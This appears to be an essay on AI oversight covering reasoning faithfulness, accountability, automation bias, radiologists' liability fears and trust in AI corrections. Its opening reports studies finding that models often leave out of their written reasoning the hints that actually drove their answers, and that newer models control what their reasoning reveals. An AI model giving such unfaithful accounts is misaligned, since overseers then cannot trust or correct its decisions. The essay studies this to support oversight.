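Many language models write out a series of steps before they answer. These steps can form a sensible argument that leaves out what determined the answer, so they may not explain it, even though they come from the model itself and anyone can read them.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer by adding a hint to a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, an accurate account of the reasoning should mention the hint. When Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), the models mentioned the hint in well under half of the cases where they had used it.

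In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that newer models can do harder tasks without writing out the steps and have more control over what their written reasoning reveals. The institute still finds written reasoning useful for oversight and does not think other methods can fully replace it.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer, depending on what the reader wants from it. If an AI draws a route through a maze, the reader can check each step however the AI found the route. Similarly, a doctor who reads that a shadow has grown since last year can compare the two scans and learn something about the patient, even if the growth didn't affect the model's answer.

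Unfaithful reasoning is a bigger problem for an investigator. If a bank's model turned Rosa down because of her age but wrote only about her debts, its log would contain a plausible but false account of the decision. The bank should therefore treat the written reasoning as a clue to the cause and test it by running the model again with only her age changed.

### Making people answer for their decisions

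Accountability might also improve decisions by giving people a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a simulated flight task. Participants had reliable gauges and an automated aid that sometimes failed. They made an error of omission if they missed a problem that the aid had not reported, and an error of commission if they followed an instruction from the aid that the gauges contradicted.

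People the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of these errors. They could avoid errors by checking the gauges more often. Accountability would be much less help to people who have no similar way to check the system, such as a radiologist who has 36 seconds for each scan and gets no reasons from System O.

Accountability can also make thinking worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed many experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thought when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to someone whose view they do not know. That person should also be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how people decided than in the particular result.

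People who must justify a decision to someone whose views they already know tend to say what that person wants to hear. If they learn that they must justify a decision only after they have made it, they tend to look for ways to defend it, so a hospital that questions doctors only after a complaint is likely to get defences of old decisions. A doctor who knows in advance that a colleague will discuss a random selection of this week's scans has more reason to think carefully about all of them.

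### Judging the process or the outcome

Researchers writing for SERVSIG, a services research network, seem to disagree with Lerner and Tetlock about what people should be held accountable for. They advise firms that employees stay more alert when held accountable for the outcome as well as the process.

Judging people by outcomes is unreliable because luck affects outcomes. Suppose each radiologist at a hospital sees ten patients with cancer in a year. Careful radiologists have a 10% chance of missing each cancer and careless ones have a 30% chance. If the hospital disciplines anyone who misses two or more cancers, it will punish about 26% of the careful radiologists and let off about 15% of the careless ones.

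Judging decisions by the process behind them avoids punishing people for bad luck, but it can turn into box-ticking. Spatola warns that human oversight can become "procedural theater" when officials have too little time or opportunity to question an AI system's output.

The right choice probably depends on how easily people can find the correct answer. In the flight simulator, the gauges showed what was happening, so it was fair to judge people on accuracy. For a difficult scan, it makes more sense to ask what the radiologist looked at and why they agreed with the AI. SERVSIG's contributors also recommend asking employees to explain what they reviewed and why they approved it, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. A hospital could use both methods by asking doctors to explain individual decisions and judging outcomes only over enough cases for luck to even out.

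### Following the AI for protection

Fear of blame can push doctors towards an AI's answer, even a wrong one. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw supposed AI results, which the researchers had made wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The radiologists sometimes believed the hospital would keep these results on file and sometimes believed it would delete them.

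| Session | Missed follow-ups on X-rays where the AI missed a problem | Needless follow-ups on X-rays where the AI gave a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong AI results caused most of the harm, but keeping them on file seems to have added to it. Radiologists ordered more needless follow-ups when they thought the AI's warning would be kept on record. A record meant to make people accountable can therefore make them less willing to use their own judgement.

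Outlining the suspicious area reduced the number of missed problems. The reason is unclear, since an AI that found nothing would have had nothing to outline. With only six radiologists and 12 wrong results, the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

The radiologists' caution makes sense if juries punish doctors who overrule an AI. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking members of the public to act as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 73% of jurors sided with the patient if an AI had detected the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In a similar case about cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%.

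This gives doctors more reason to accept an AI's flags than to dismiss them. Suppose an AI flags 60 scans, of which 10 show cancer. A radiologist who dismisses 45 of the 50 false alarms spares those patients a needless test, but none of them will know it. If the same radiologist also dismisses one real cancer, that patient may sue. The radiologist's safest course is to accept every flag, but then the hospital gets no benefit from having a person check the flags.

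When Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told jurors in the brain case how often the AI's warnings were false alarms, the share siding with the patient fell to about half. A hospital that keeps good records of its AI's errors could use them to defend a doctor who had reasonable grounds for overruling the AI. The hospital could also ask doctors to justify some of the cases in which they agreed with the AI, so that agreeing isn't an easy way to avoid questions.

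### Whether corrections earn trust

People who receive a decision may not reward a process that catches its own mistakes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to plan a term's courses with a simulated human adviser. Some advisers failed to notice that a course was not allowed. Depending on the group, the adviser corrected the mistake alone, the adviser asked an AI to check the plan, or an AI stepped in automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

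After an adviser made a mistake, people trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use them again, but they did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake. With only about 26 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. Trust in the adviser fell least when the AI stepped in automatically, although this difference could be due to chance.

If the main result is right, advisers have a reason to hide their corrections. A hospital that shows patients every error its checks caught may look worse than one that shows none, even if its final diagnoses are better. Patients' trust is therefore a poor guide to whether the checks work, and the hospital may need to protect staff who report mistakes.

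### Finding out whether a measure earns trust

The evidence favours measures that make errors easy to see and that people have the time and a reason to use. A source link makes an error easy to see for someone who opens it, and a drawn route does so for almost anyone. Accountability can give people a reason to check, provided they can find the right answer and agreeing with the AI is not the safest way to avoid blame. Without these conditions, the same measures may still make people more confident or more willing to follow the system without good reason.

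A hospital can test for this directly. Spatola recommends checking whether people can still detect a system's failures after repeated use. The hospital could mix old scans with known diagnoses into its doctors' ordinary work, some with correct system outputs and some with incorrect ones. If a new display raised the share of correct outputs that doctors followed from 90% to 95%, and the share of incorrect ones from 60% to 65%, it would have made them follow the system more often whether it was right or wrong, like the reassuring display at the start of this section.

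The test would need a lot of scans. If 20 doctors each saw 40 wrong outputs with each display, that five-point difference would be only 40 decisions out of 800. The hospital would also have to spread the wrong outputs over several months. Doctors who came across one every few minutes would soon start checking everything, so the test would not show how they behave with a system that is nearly always right.
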